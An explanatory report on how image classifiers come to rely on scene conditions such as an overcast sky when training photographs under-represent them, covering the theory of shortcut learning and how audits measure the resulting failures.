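# How missing scene conditions in training images cause classifier failures, and how audits find them

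## Scene conditions, training photographs and the terms of the problem

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "church" or "warehouse". Developers collect photographs, label each with its correct class, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Anything in the photographs that improves the match can shape the classifier. That includes scene conditions, which are properties of the setting rather than the object: weather, light, season and background.

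Suppose a team builds a classifier to tell churches from other buildings. Nearly all of its church photographs show clear skies, while its photographs of town halls, houses and warehouses show every sort of weather. The classifier does well in testing but starts to miss churches when somebody uses it through a grey November. In the training photographs, a grey sky was decent evidence that a building was not a church, and the classifier may have learned to use the sky as well as the steeples.

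The case is an illustration, and no published study appears to have measured how far a church classifier relies on the sky. LSUn Church is a real collection of roughly the right kind, with photographs of churches, cathedrals, temples and towers. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network designs, used it to train an image generator. It describes the backgrounds as usually sky but doesn't count how many are clear or overcast.

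Published audits of other classifiers have found fairly similar problems. According to *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022), a scene classifier did worse on photographs of bridges taken from the bridge itself than on those taken away from it with mountains or water in the background. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (2021) found a bridge classifier that responded to buildings in the background. Both papers present these as qualitative results, so they are better evidence that such biases occur than of how much they matter. The example closest in structure involves skateboards. In the training photographs that *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* examines, skateboards very often appear with a person, and a typical classifier comes to rely on the person and fails to recognise a skateboard on its own.

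### Training, and testing on held-out images

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the aim of training as finding a function $f$ that minimises

$$E_{(x,y)\sim\hat{P}}[J(f(x),y)]$$

where $x$ is an input (here a photograph), $y$ is its label, $J$ is a penalty for wrong answers and $\hat{P}$ is the distribution of the training data. The distribution that the classifier will meet in the world, $P$, does not appear in the expression. If $\hat{P}$ contains almost no overcast churches, then mistakes on overcast churches add almost nothing to the quantity that training makes small.

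Good accuracy on the training photographs is weak evidence that a classifier will work on new ones, because a large network can memorise the photographs it trains on. Developers therefore hold some images back. The later version (2021) of Suresh and Guttag's paper, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, gives a typical division of 1,000 examples: 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model, and 300 kept unused until a final test. This test can reveal memorisation but not a missing scene condition, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs and show the same skies.

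A classifier can score well overall and still fail on every member of a small group. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) describes a hypothetical population in which 99% of people belong to one group and 1% to another. A model that is always right about the large group and always wrong about the small one has an error rate of 1%, which would pass where 5% is acceptable. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) warns that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict performance after deployment, particularly if the classifier has learned misleading features in training.

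Would a bigger test set help? Goldman and Tsotsos argue that it would not, and their reason is worth following. Let $R_i$ be 1 if image $i$ got into the test collection and 0 if it did not, and let $p_i$ be the classifier's accuracy on that image. If $N$ is the number of images that the classifier could ever meet and $n$ the number in the collection, the expected squared error of the measured accuracy is

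$$E[\rho^2]\cdot\frac{(N-1)(N-n)}{nN}\cdot\sigma_p^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $R$ and $p$, and $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of $p$, which is at most 1/4 when each answer is simply right or wrong. The correlation is zero on average only if whether an image is collected is unrelated to how easy it is to classify. If overcast churches are both hard for the classifier and unlikely to be collected, the correlation is positive and the measured accuracy is too high. With a correlation of 0.1, a collection covering half of all possible images gives an estimate no better than one from 100 images drawn at random, with an average error of up to five percentage points.

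The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Social scientists count a correlation of that size as small, and Goldman and Tsotsos concede that nobody knows what value is realistic for photographs or can work it out from the collection alone. Even without a known value, adding photographs from the same source adds more of the same kinds of sky.

### Representation bias

Suresh and Guttag (2019) call the underlying fault representation bias. It arises when the training distribution "samples too few examples from a particular part of the input space". The input space is everything the classifier might receive, and churches photographed under overcast skies are one part of it. The learned function $f$ is less certain in parts with few training examples.

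A fairly drawn sample can still contain too few examples of a condition. Statisticians speak of selection bias when the sample does not match the population, so that $\hat{P}$ differs from $P$. Suresh and Guttag point out that representation bias can occur without selection bias. Their example is a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom pregnant people may make up 5%. Even if the sample reproduces that share exactly, the model will probably be less robust for pregnant patients because it has less data on them. Similarly, an accurate sample of church photographs from a dry country would contain few overcast ones. Fairer sampling would not fix this, so the team would have to photograph churches under cloud more often than cloud occurs.

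A mismatch between places or times produces the same gap. In another of Suresh and Guttag's examples, data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years earlier. A sampling method that reaches only some cases also produces the gap, as when medical records exist only for patients whom doctors thought ill enough to screen. Even a large dataset can be lopsided. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, about 45% of the images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Shankar and colleagues in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse at some categories, including "bridegroom", on images from countries such as Pakistan and India.

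The term is slightly ambiguous. Under the 2021 version of the definition, the sample under-represents some group and the model then fails to generalise to it. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the bias as a feature of the dataset, however the data are later used. This report adopts the second usage because it is more convenient for an audit. Counting the sky conditions in a collection is a separate task from testing a classifier, and a collection can have a bad gap without the classifier performing worse.

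### How collections come to miss conditions

Researchers have known since at least 2011 that image datasets differ systematically from the visual world and from one another. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from. Most of the datasets' makers had intended them to be as varied as possible, yet the classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. Most people in the two researchers' laboratories, given three images from each dataset, got more than 75% right. Some of this reflects the datasets' different purposes, since one may favour street scenes and another single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for chance.

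Classifiers trained on datasets with these signatures did worse on other datasets. For the task of deciding whether an image contains a car, classifiers reached a mean average precision of 53.4 out of 100 when tested on the dataset they had learned from, and 27.5 when tested on the others (the measure is high when images with a car rank above images without one). These figures come from the recognition methods of 2011 and should not be carried over to current networks. The experiment also did not isolate weather. Torralba and Efros admit that nobody can compare a dataset with the visual world directly, because the comparison would need another dataset, which could be biased too. They did establish that datasets assembled from much the same source, the internet, can still differ enough to make a classifier trained on one perform worse on another.

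Training images lack some scene conditions partly because of how people fill a dataset. Goldman and Tsotsos describe the usual routine, in which the makers choose the classes, often set a number of images for each, gather images with search engines or cameras until they have enough, and then sort and annotate them. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling. A quota for church images controls how many there are but leaves the weather in them uncontrolled. Goldman and Tsotsos recall the statistician Jerzy Neyman's demonstration that a non-random sample of Italian towns gave poor results for the variables that the samplers had not controlled.

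Datasets also reflect photographers' habits. People tend to photograph a given object in similar ways, which Torralba and Efros call capture bias. They noticed that almost all the mugs in a Google image search had the handle on the right. People probably also photograph buildings mostly in good weather, when they are out sightseeing and the stone looks its best, but counts are harder to find. Goldman and Tsotsos suggest that sunny images may be more likely to enter a dataset and that a model may then do badly on dark ones, but they have not measured this.

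Search engines return only particular types of images for a keyword, as Torralba and Efros put it, and the top results are the easiest to collect. If the ranking favours attractive pictures, it will place churches against blue sky above churches in drizzle, though this too is only a plausible guess.

Most people who train a classifier use data that somebody else has already collected. Shahbazi and colleagues call this "found data" and note that data scientists usually have no control over how it was collected. One exception is BDD100K, a set of driving videos from four locations that was designed to cover a wide range of weather. That required thinking of weather beforehand, which is natural for driving but much less so for a catalogue of churches.

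### Class labels, condition labels and counter-examples

Classifiers are trained on images with class labels, which name the object shown (e.g. "church"), while condition labels describe the scene (e.g. "overcast"). Training requires only class labels, so a typical collection has one for every image but doesn't record what the sky was like.

Some collections include both kinds of information. SkyFinder, a set of outdoor camera images, has metadata for clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and other weather, though not for every image. *Segmenting Sky Pixels in Images* (2017) used it to test a network that marks which pixels of a picture are sky, and split the results by weather. The network struggled with snow and sleet and did better on cloudy images. It scored lower than expected on clear skies because more than 1,200 of the clear-sky images came from a single camera with no sky in view. The weather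 labels for those images were presumably correct, but they didn't record that the sky was out of view, so the average score alone would have made clear weather look like the cause.

With both labels, an auditor can distinguish two situations that call for different remedies. The church example has a gap in one class, because the condition is rare in that class and common in the others. This gap produces a spurious correlation, a statistical link in the training data between a label and a feature that does not define the label. If the photographs of every building type lacked overcast skies, there would be a gap in all classes. Grey sky would then not be correlated with any label, so any failure under cloud would need another explanation.

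Neither kind of gap proves anything about the classifier. The auditor has to show dependence, meaning that the output changes when the condition changes and the object stays the same. The most direct evidence comes from labelled counter-examples, which are images that break the training pattern and are labelled for both object and condition, such as a church tagged as photographed under an overcast sky. A collection can lack labelled counter-examples even if it contains a few overcast churches, because without condition labels nobody can find those pictures and check how the classifier does on them.

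Counter-examples can also come from the other classes. Boats in photographs are almost always on water, and Torralba and Efros ask how anyone can be sure that a classifier relies on the boat and not the water. They propose adding many images of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. They did not test how many are needed, because the test would itself require a huge amount of labelled data.

### What an auditor may have to work with

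Auditors often have images with class labels but no labels for scene conditions. They can still see which churches the classifier gets wrong and look for what those images share. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) addresses this case. It finds keywords that describe the bias, then infers the missing condition labels with CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space so that a picture can be compared with a phrase.

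An auditor has a harder task when the images are unlabelled. Suppose a client supplies a folder of field photographs, and the classifier answers "church" less often on grey days. Without class labels, the auditor cannot tell whether the classifier is missing churches or whether fewer of the grey-day photographs show churches. The auditor can pay people to label the photographs, but labelling does not add conditions that are missing from the folder.

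Sometimes no suitable images exist. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) explains that collecting them is hard because a fair test needs pictures that match the original data in everything except the chosen change, and researchers usually can't access the process that produced that data. An image generator can instead produce counterfactual images, in which one property changes and the rest stays the same. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) has the user name the attributes to vary. In *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) drop that requirement and use an optimisation procedure to search for changes that flip the classifier's answer. They acknowledge that they assume the generators and language tools are good enough for the job. That assumption may not hold in the church case, because a generator also learns from photographs and its training data may include few overcast churches.

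Finally, the auditor may have only the classifier and a description of its task, such as recognising churches. The auditor must then decide which conditions to try before testing. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives this work to an AI agent, which receives a classifier, the name of a concept and a library of functions for running experiments. Its instructions require it to wait for the resulting images and confidence scores before it offers an analysis. The functions give the agent much more than a description of the task, which could suggest checking overcast skies but could not supply the images of churches under overcast skies needed for the test.

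## How a missing condition becomes something the classifier depends on

### Two kinds of gap

Too few overcast skies in the church photographs can harm a church classifier in different ways, depending on the photographs of the other buildings. If overcast skies are rare only in the church photographs, the classifier learns to treat a grey sky as evidence against "church", even when the building plainly has a steeple.

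If cloudy photographs are missing from every class, training doesn't teach the classifier to use the sky as evidence. But clouds also change how the building looks. They remove hard shadows and lower the contrast, and a pale spire that stood out against blue may almost vanish against white. Two classifiers can agree on every clear-sky photograph and disagree about the same church under cloud, and the training data give no reason to prefer either. Which one the team gets depends on the network's design and the random numbers used to start training.

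The errors should also differ. When only one class has the gap, they mostly run in one direction, so the classifier misses overcast churches but does unusually well on overcast warehouses. A gap in all classes gives no reason to expect errors in a particular direction. An auditor could treat one-directional errors as a hint that only one class has the gap, but not as proof, because a classifier with a gap in all classes might happen to err in the same way.

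There is little evidence on gaps that affect every class. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reports two relevant experiments. In the first, the researchers added a line to every image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and made the line brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might. The line had nothing to do with the class, yet the accuracy of a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, fell by at least 27%. In the second, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. When every test photograph was greenish, accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more.

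In the experiment with cats and dogs, Nagarajan and colleagues trace the fall in accuracy to a correlation that nobody would see by eye, between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels. So an auditor who finds the same share of cloudy skies in every class should still be a little careful, because something related to cloud, such as contrast, could differ between the classes.

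### The church example in numbers

Suppose that half of the photographs in the collection are of churches. Of these, 95% show a clear sky and 5% an overcast one, while the photographs of other buildings are split evenly between the two. Suppose also that sky and shape are independent given the class, so that photographs of churches with prominent steeples are no more likely to show a clear sky than those of other churches.

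The log-odds of "church" are the natural logarithm of the probability of "church" divided by the probability of "other". They are zero when the two are equally likely. Under these assumptions Bayes' rule splits them into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{church}\mid\text{sky, shape})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{sky, shape})}=\ln\frac{P(\text{church})}{P(\text{other})}+\ln\frac{P(\text{sky}\mid\text{church})}{P(\text{sky}\mid\text{other})}+\ln\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{church})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{other})}$$

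The first term on the right is zero because the classes are equally common. A clear sky adds ln(0.95/0.5) = +0.64, and an overcast sky adds ln(0.05/0.5) = −2.30. An overcast sky is strong evidence against a church because it appears in half of the images of other buildings but only 5% of church images, while a clear sky is weak evidence for a church because it is common in both classes.

If a building's shape contributes +2.0, the probability of "church" based on shape alone is 0.88. A clear sky raises the total to 2.64 and the probability to 0.93, while an overcast sky lowers the total to about −0.30 and the probability to 0.42, so the classifier labels the same building "other". The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures of weather.

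| Overcast share, churches / others | Clear sky adds | Overcast sky adds | P(church), clear | P(church), overcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 50% | +0.64 | −2.30 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 5% / 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% / 10% | +0.05 | −0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 40% / 80% | +1.10 | −0.69 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 0% / 50% | +0.69 | no finite value | 0.94 | tends to 0 |

The sky term depends on the ratio between the two classes' shares of overcast photographs. If 5% of the photographs in each class are overcast, the term vanishes, although overcast photographs are just as rare among churches as before. If 40% of church photographs and 80% of photographs of other buildings are overcast, the penalty for cloud is the same as with 5% and 10%, even though 40% is not a shortage.

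If no church is overcast, the ratio is zero and its logarithm has no finite value. A procedure that fits the weights by reducing the training penalty can then keep strengthening the evidence against "church" for as long as it runs, because each increase lowers the penalty slightly. Usually it stops only because of regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights, or because the team ends training. The size of the dependence therefore comes partly from a technical setting chosen without regard to weather. A crude form of regularisation adds one imaginary clear church and one imaginary overcast church to the collection. With 100 real church photographs the sky term is then −3.9, and with 1,000 it is −6.2. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, meet a similar difficulty when a straight boundary separates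 the whole training set. The unregularised penalty then has no well-defined minimum, so they define the solution as the limit as regularisation weakens towards zero.

If no photograph of any class is overcast, the ratio is 0/0 and the formula gives no answer at all.

A real network receives pixels rather than separate values for sky and shape, and cloud probably changes the shape evidence too. The arithmetic describes what an ideal classifier would do with the information, which is useful to compare with what a network does.

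### Optimal in training and wrong after a shift

Using the sky in this way makes the classifier more accurate on photographs from the same source as its training data. Of the overcast training photographs with shape evidence of +2.0, only 42% show churches, so "other" is the better answer. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, between the test loss and the covariance between a model's output and the spurious feature. Some reliance on the feature can therefore improve performance as long as new data resemble the training data.

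The same rule causes errors if the classifier is used in a region where half the church photographs and half the others are overcast. There, 88% of overcast photographs with shape evidence of +2.0 show churches, but the classifier answers "other" to all of them. It also makes the opposite error, though less often. Under a clear sky it answers "church" whenever the shape evidence exceeds −0.64, so it may mislabel a town hall with a clock tower.

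An ordinary test, with photographs from the same collection, hides all this. If the classifier is right about 98% of clear churches and 50% of overcast ones, its accuracy on churches is

$$0.95\times 98\%+0.05\times 50\%=95.6\%$$

Few teams would worry about a score of 95.6%, but the same classifier would score 59.6% if 80% of the churches in a winter's photographs were overcast. Labeling the conditions in the test set would be of limited help, because a test set of 300 photographs, half of them churches, would contain only seven or eight overcast churches.

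*Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports tests of a network trained to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The network's average accuracy was 94.61%, but its accuracy on blond men, the worst group, was 40.35%. Sex is not a scene condition, but the same arithmetic applies when a scene condition is rare in the training images.

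### Simple cues come first

The sky matters in the church example because shape provides only moderate evidence. If shape contributed +8.0, the probability of "church" would still be 0.997 under an overcast sky. People rarely confuse a church with a warehouse, so shape should be nearly sufficient, and an ideal classifier would give nearly the same answers when the sky is overcast. Networks often don't, and much of the theory since 2018 is about why.

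One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. In their artificial data, one input separates the two classes with a single cut. Other inputs separate them just as perfectly but need several cuts, because the classes lie in alternating bands. They prove that a network with one hidden layer puts nearly all its weight on the input that needs one cut. That weight ends up larger than the weight on a banded input by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the weight on a banded input hardly moves from its starting value.

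The researchers then made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a small photograph of a car or a truck, always pairing 0 with the car. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. To test what each network relied on, they shuffled either the digits or the photographs across images. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

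In another experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time and the complex cues were always right. Small networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. Without the simple cue, the same networks learned the complex cues and scored 100%. A log-odds calculation cannot explain this, because relying on the simple cue lowered accuracy even on data from the training distribution.

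Applying this result to photographs is conjecture. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple, but they do not show it for natural scenes. The sky looks like a good candidate for a simple feature, because a classifier could read much of it from the brightness and colour of the upper part of the picture. But in the church example, a classifier that used only the sky would be right 72.5% of the time, well below the 95% for Shah and colleagues' noisy cue, so their result gives no direct reason to expect a church classifier to ignore steeples altogether. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the early demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition and prove the bias, both for networks with a single hidden layer.

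Later work has made simplicity bias look less inevitable. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeated the experiment with stacked pictures but changed the activation function, the small formula that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual function produced the familiar shortcut. Learned functions could steer the network towards either half of the image, but they did not remove shortcut learning completely.

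The amount of data may matter as well. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and its exceptions. A simple rule is short but leaves exceptions, and as the data grow, these add up until a more complex rule gives a shorter total description. For churches, this suggests that a collection ten times larger, with the same 5% of overcast skies, could move a network from relying on the sky towards relying on the steeple. If no church were overcast, extra photographs would add no overcast churches to the exceptions. In some cases, the theory predicts that more data does harm by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning. The paper tests its account only on partly synthetic data.

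Balancing the collection may not fully fix the problem either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that a model's preference for simple rules can make it perform worse on some groups because they are harder for it, even when the groups are equal in size and there is no obvious shortcut. Overcast churches could be such a group if low contrast makes them harder to recognise.

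### When one cue weakens the training signal for another

Simplicity bias describes which cue a network favours, and gradient starvation is a proposed reason why it then fails to learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones.

This dependence results from cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong answers. In each training step, an image shifts the network's output toward the correct label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that label. At the start p is about 0.5, so the strength is 0.5. Once the network has learned to classify the image from its sky, p may be 0.99 and the strength only 0.01. The image still contains a steeple, but hardly any training signal remains for learning it.

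*Gradient Starvation* turns this into a definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data, and let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

The theorem shows that strengthening one feature weakens the learned response to another when the two features differ in strength and training couples them. It applies to very wide networks that behave almost like linear models, with two classes and two features, and its derivation assumes weak coupling.

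A toy experiment in the same paper shows that a small change in the training data can make a network ignore one of its inputs. The researchers trained a small network on points in a plane, where a curved boundary fitted the data well. They then moved the points slightly, so that the horizontal position alone could separate the classes by a narrow gap. The network stopped using the vertical position, and longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different architecture did not change this.

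The paper's remedy gives some support to its diagnosis. It adds a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the training signal fades. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. In a test with coloured digits, the network trained with the penalty still responded to colour but had also learned the shapes. The researchers tuned the method's settings separately for each hair colour, and for the digits they used the test condition in tuning, so the gains are probably larger than a team without that information would get.

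Theory from 2026 partly supports and partly complicates this picture of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, again for very wide networks, that the network learns a spurious feature faster than the real one early in training if the two features meet a certain condition. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, avoid the near-linear approximation and analyse a two-layer network with the ordinary training procedure. In their data, the real signal is whether two inputs differ, which no straight boundary can capture, and the spurious cue is a single input. The network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and the cue then suppresses the signal.

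The outcome of training depends on how common the exceptions are. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the exceptions' share of the data shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on them also tends to zero, even when there is enough data for the network to learn the signal if the cue were absent. If the share stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the signal but also keeps the cue, in separate parts of the network. A collection with almost no overcast churches is closer to the first case, and one with a steady 5% is closer to the second, which they leave unproven.

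*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that the weakening signal can help a network learn the neglected feature. In a training set with 950 churches under clear skies and 50 under overcast skies, the total pulls start at 475 and 25. When p has reached 0.99 for the clear images and 0.42 for the overcast ones, the totals are 9.5 and 29, so the overcast images now pull about three times as hard as the clear ones. According to the paper, this change can overcome simplicity bias in sufficiently capable models. The gradient starvation account starts from the same weakening signal but reaches the opposite conclusion, and neither account establishes how a network trained on ordinary photographs of buildings would behave.

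### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues asked why a classifier would use a spurious cue when it doesn't need one. They studied tasks that rule out the usual explanations: shape determines the label perfectly, a linear boundary is enough to predict the label from shape, and the cue takes only two values and is independent of shape given the class.

In the simplest version, the classifier does not fail. If shape is on the horizontal axis and sky on the vertical one, and each takes the value −1 or +1, the four combinations are the corners of a rectangle. A maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, draws a vertical line through the middle, so the sky has no effect on its output. The line stays the same however few points lie in the rare corners, because only their position matters.

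Real images do not sit at four points. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a maximum-margin classifier needs larger weights as the number of training images grows, and they suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. The rare group is small, so small weights on shape are enough to separate it. The cheapest solution overall is then to let the sky deal with the common group and to use shape, with those small weights, for the rest. They call the difference in required weights a geometric skew. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed for the rare group divided by the size needed for all the images, both using shape alone. When the cue has the values −1 and +1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

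$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

At $r=1$ the upper bound is zero and the classifier does not favour the spurious cue. At $r=0.04$ the weight is at least 0.6, and as $r$ tends to zero the lower bound tends to 1. With a weight near 1, reversing the cue moves an image's score by about 2, enough to push it from safely on the correct side of the boundary to the wrong side. The lower bound is informative only when $r$ is below 1/4, so we can conclude little from the theorem about moderate imbalances.

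A statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. In the four-point example, the early steps push the weight on the sky in proportion to $2p-1$, where $p$ is now the share of training images in which the sky agrees with the label. Later steps undo this very slowly. The sky's contribution, relative to that of shape, is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

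after training time $t$. Going from a thousand units of time to a million only doubles $\ln t$, and so only halves this bound.

To isolate the effect in networks, the researchers took a balanced set of images and duplicated those in which the cue agreed with the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying an image does not move any point, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the duplicated set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than those trained on the balanced set, both with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10 photographs. The theorems cover only linear classifiers. In those easy tasks, a classifier trained on data without either skew does not depend on the cue, but the researchers expect other causes in harder tasks and deeper networks.

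Researchers still disagree about how much the preference for wide margins contributes to shortcut learning. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn better features later. It attributes that failure to the margin preference, and shows that a model can depend on a shortcut even when the stable feature predicts the label perfectly and the model has no surplus capacity.

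Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reply that margins cannot be the only major cause, because in their analysis the preference for shortcuts can survive methods that control the margin, including the penalty on large outputs from *Gradient Starvation*. They model the training data as clusters, such as clear churches and overcast churches. If the clusters' centres $\mu_k$ lie at right angles to one another, the size of the weight that a linear network learns for cluster $k$ is

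$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Set the length of each $\mu_k$ to 1. In the church example clear churches are 47.5% of all photographs and overcast churches 2.5%. With $V=1$ the weights are 0.32 and 0.02, a ratio of about thirteen. With no variance both are 1 and the imbalance makes no difference.

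On this account, large clusters dominate because the images within them vary, as photographs of churches do. The formula assumes squared error, whereas most classifiers use cross-entropy, but Lim and colleagues found similar behaviour in a ResNet and on several image collections. In one of these, Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. The features that a network should learn fastest under their theory were in the background of these images.

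### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can classify every training photograph correctly, including the overcast churches, and still depend on the sky, because it memorises the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA and Waterbirds to study how this changes with a network's size. They trained with a penalty reweighted to give each combination of class and condition the same total influence, which requires condition labels.

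On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit every training image. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets, so a team looking only at the average would have chosen the large models.

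Sagawa and colleagues explain this as a tendency to memorise as few images as possible. Suppose the correlation is stronger than in the running example, with clear skies in 95% of 1,000 church photographs and overcast skies in 95% of 1,000 photographs of other buildings. A network that classifies by sky has to memorise the 100 exceptions. If the building's shape is unclear in 15% of the photographs, a network that classifies by shape has to memorise 300. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, but memorising more images takes larger weights, and training tends to favour the network with smaller weights, which here is the one that uses the sky.

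With the original figures, half of the images of other buildings have clear skies, so a network that used only the sky would have to memorise 550 exceptions. The network seems more likely to learn a mixed rule that uses shape but counts an overcast sky against "church".

The researchers' simulations are consistent with this explanation. Larger models did worse on the rare groups when the common groups made up most of the data and the spurious feature was less noisy than the real one. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better. The formal theorem requires much more extreme data, with at most about one exception in 2,000 images, and applies to a linear model with added noise features that it can use for memorising. In the experiments, models of every size did badly on the worst group without the reweighted penalty, which requires condition labels. A smaller network would therefore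 not have fixed the problem for a team that trained in the ordinary way.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small share of the neurons in trained networks accounts for the memorised exceptions. Interfering with those neurons sharply reduced accuracy on the rare groups and barely changed it on the common ones. A church classifier may similarly label every overcast church in its training set correctly because it has memorised those particular pictures, so an auditor needs to test it on overcast churches from outside the training set.

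## How large the failures are when the scene changes

Theory explains how a classifier could come to depend on the sky, but not how many churches it would then miss. Researchers have measured similar failures in wildlife photographs, satellite images, everyday photographs and generated pictures of dogs. The losses range from almost nothing to about half of the classifier's accuracy. The strength of the evidence about causes also varies. Some researchers deliberately created a gap in the training images or counted the affected images, while others presumed a gap from the errors without examining the training images.

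### Animals in unfamiliar places

An early test, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), used images from twenty camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer picks the view or waits for good light. Systems trained on images from a handful of locations did poorly at recognising animals at others, especially when they had to name the species and not just find the animal.

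The training images certainly had a gap, because none came from the test locations. The gap affected every class, since no species appeared against the new backgrounds. But locations also differ in their light, and probably in which animals visit them, so the loss cannot be attributed to the background alone. There may also have been a gap specific to one class. If a single camera supplied most of the images of one species, the systems would have learned to treat that camera's clearing as evidence for the species. The systems date from 2018, and their results are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

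### Background and light in ordinary photographs

*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) examined how often such factors accompany mistakes in everyday photographs. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which developers use for testing, with three typical images of the same class, meaning those that a standard network had classified correctly with the highest confidence. They then marked which of sixteen factors made the image different, including background, brighter light and darker light.

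Annotators ticked background for around 80% of the images, which makes it nearly useless for telling images apart. The researchers therefore kept one main factor per image, the one closest to the annotator's written explanation. For each factor they calculated

$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\text{accuracy on images with the factor}}{1-\text{overall accuracy}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. A Vision Transformer, a common type of network, classified 84% of all images correctly. Its ratios were 2.02 to 2.11 for unusual texture, objects partly hidden by others, and unusual subtypes such as rare breeds, so it got about a third of the images in each of these groups wrong.

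Scene conditions mattered less. In plots for a series of ResNet-50 networks, the error rate on images with an unusual background is about 1.0 to 1.1 times the overall error rate. For darker images, it is roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times the overall rate, depending on how the researchers altered colours during training. If the overall error rate is 16%, a ratio of 1.05 means 16.8% on images with an unusual background, a difference few users would notice.

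This is some reason not to blame the scene for every failure, but it is weaker evidence that scene conditions are harmless. The researchers also annotated 12,000 training images and found much the same mix of factors as in the validation set, so the validation set, like other held-out images, is probably missing the same conditions as the training set. Annotators marked fewer than 1% of images as brighter than the typical ones, so even conditions that do occur can have few examples.

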